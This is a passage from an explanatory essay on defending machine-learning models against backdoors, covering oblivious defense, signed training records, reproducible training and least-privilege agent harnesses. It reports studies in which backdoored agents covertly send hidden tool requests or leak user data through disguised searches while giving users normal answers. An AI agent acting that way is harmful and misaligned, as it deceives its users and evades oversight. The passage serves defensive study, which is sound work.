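Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan later argued that a defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

Their method comes from research in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Take a program that adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits of the result. It is right for 85 percent of questions, but somebody may have tampered with the answer to 27 + 45. Instead of asking that question, the user picks a random number, say 61, and asks three others:

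```
27 + 61   =  88
45 − 61   =  84       (−16, counted round from 100)
88 + 84   =  72       (172, last two digits)
```

The answer is right, even though the program was never given the original question. The person who tampered with the program's answer to 27 + 45 can't know which questions will replace it, and can't falsify the answers to most of them without making the program visibly unreliable. If errors are independent, all three answers are right in about 61 percent of attempts (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85), so the user repeats the procedure with new random numbers and takes the most common result.

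The same idea works for a model if the true answer for one input can be worked out from the true answers for several random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for true answers that are close to a linear function, in which each part of the input contributes in proportion to its size, or close to a polynomial. They also prove it for answers close to a Fourier-heavy function. These functions include short decision trees and rules that depend on only a few yes-or-no facts.

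For the last class, the defender can produce an entire clean model. For linear and polynomial functions, the defender cleans one answer at a time, which takes less computation. Neither method requires the model's weights. The defender assumes only that the suspicious model is accurate on average, which can be tested. The cleaned answers can still be wrong, but they will be essentially the same whether or not the original model contained a backdoor.

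The proofs assume that the true answers follow a simple rule. They don't cover photographs of traffic signs or replies in English, for which no such rule is known. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice.

Adding random noise to the input sounds similar and needs no such rule, but it protects less. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* shows that noise can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. An attacker who expects the noise can prepare larger changes or, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, corrupt the model's answers for everything close to a chosen input, so that all the noisy versions also get wrong answers.

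### Records of how a model came about

Some software defences apply to models unchanged. A model's files can contain ordinary malicious code that runs when someone loads them, and Microsoft recommends malware scanners and the usual care with the build process against it. Signatures and checksums protect a weights file as well as they protect a source code archive.

A supplier can extend this to the training by publishing a signed record:

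```
training data     checksum of every file, with its origin
training code     exact version of the program and its libraries
random numbers    starting value, and who chose it
weights           checksum of the result
signature         of the supplier
```

If somebody later discovers poisoned web pages, a record of each model's training data shows which models learned from them. But the record describes only what the supplier claims to have done, and a valid signature on it doesn't rule out a backdoor, since Jia Tan's backdoored releases of XZ had valid signatures too.

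An independent party could check the claim by repeating the training and comparing the weights, as Debian's developers do with packages. This is harder than rebuilding a program. Large training runs spread the work over many processors, and the order in which their results are added affects the last digits of the sums. Two runs can therefore end with different weights even if nobody tampered with either, unless the developers fix the order, which usually slows training. Repeating the training of a large model also costs about as much as the original training.

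Repeating the training would expose a supplier who altered the weights afterwards, but not poisoned data or altered training code. Those would produce the same backdoor again, just as rebuilding XZ from its release archive did. Wheeler's method of checking a compiler with an independent one has no direct equivalent for models, because it relies on a compiler's ability to compile its own source, and a network that reads traffic signs can't train its successor.

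The white-box theorems show that the random numbers used in training also need checking. If the supplier chose them dishonestly, anyone who repeats the training with the same numbers gets the same backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors* therefore suggests that the customer supply the numbers, that the supplier prove they are random, or that several parties generate them together. In a simple version of the last option, each party commits to a number before seeing the others', and they use the sum, which is random if at least one party is honest.

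The paper combines this with verified delegation, in which the supplier attaches a mathematical proof that the training ran as agreed. The customer can check the proof without repeating the work, but producing it takes considerably more computation than the training. Verified delegation also helps only if the customer can specify the training in full, which a customer who is paying for the supplier's expertise cannot do.

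The construction by Bogdanov and colleagues can itself serve as a record of origin. A company that trained a network with a secret can prove that the network is its own by revealing the secret. Anyone can check the proof by giving the network two inputs, and only the company can feasibly produce it. The proof doesn't show whether the company trained the network honestly.

### Restricted permissions

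A language model by itself only produces text. To send an email or delete a file, it writes a request in a fixed format, and an ordinary program, often called a harness, carries it out. The model and its harness together are called an agent. The harness can block a request, so it is a natural place to apply least privilege.

In the experiments in *SilentCall* (2026), an innocent-looking piece of context made a backdoored agent send a hidden request to one of its tools while giving the user the usual answer, so nobody reading the conversation would notice. An input filter can't remove the trigger unless the defender knows what it is. But every request passes through the harness, which can record it and block it if the task doesn't need it. The paper also found that when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agent made the hidden requests even without the trigger, which would make them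 easier to notice in the harness's records.

How much a restriction helps depends on whether the harm needs a power that the job doesn't. Some invented cases:

| Job of the model | Planted behaviour | Restriction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about company documents | send documents to an outsider | no connections outside the company | blocks it |
| Sort incoming email | delete messages | may label messages but not delete them | blocks it |
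| Search the web for the user | hide private data in the search terms | approved search service only | data may still leave |
| Write program code | insert a security flaw | code runs only after review | depends on the reviewer |
| Recognise traffic signs | misread a marked stop sign | none that leaves the job possible | no protection |

The web search example is realistic. *SilentCall* describes earlier work by Zhang and Pei in which a keyword made agents leak user information through requests disguised as ordinary retrieval. Several commercial and open-source filters failed to stop the leaks. A harness that checks only which tool the agent uses would let such requests through, so it also has to check what each request contains and where it goes.

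In the last two rows, the harm comes from the model's answer itself. A car can compare the sign with a map or with a second recognition system from another supplier, and a company can test the code with someone else's tools. These checks help only if they don't share the backdoor. Two products built on the same downloaded model may well give the same wrong answer.
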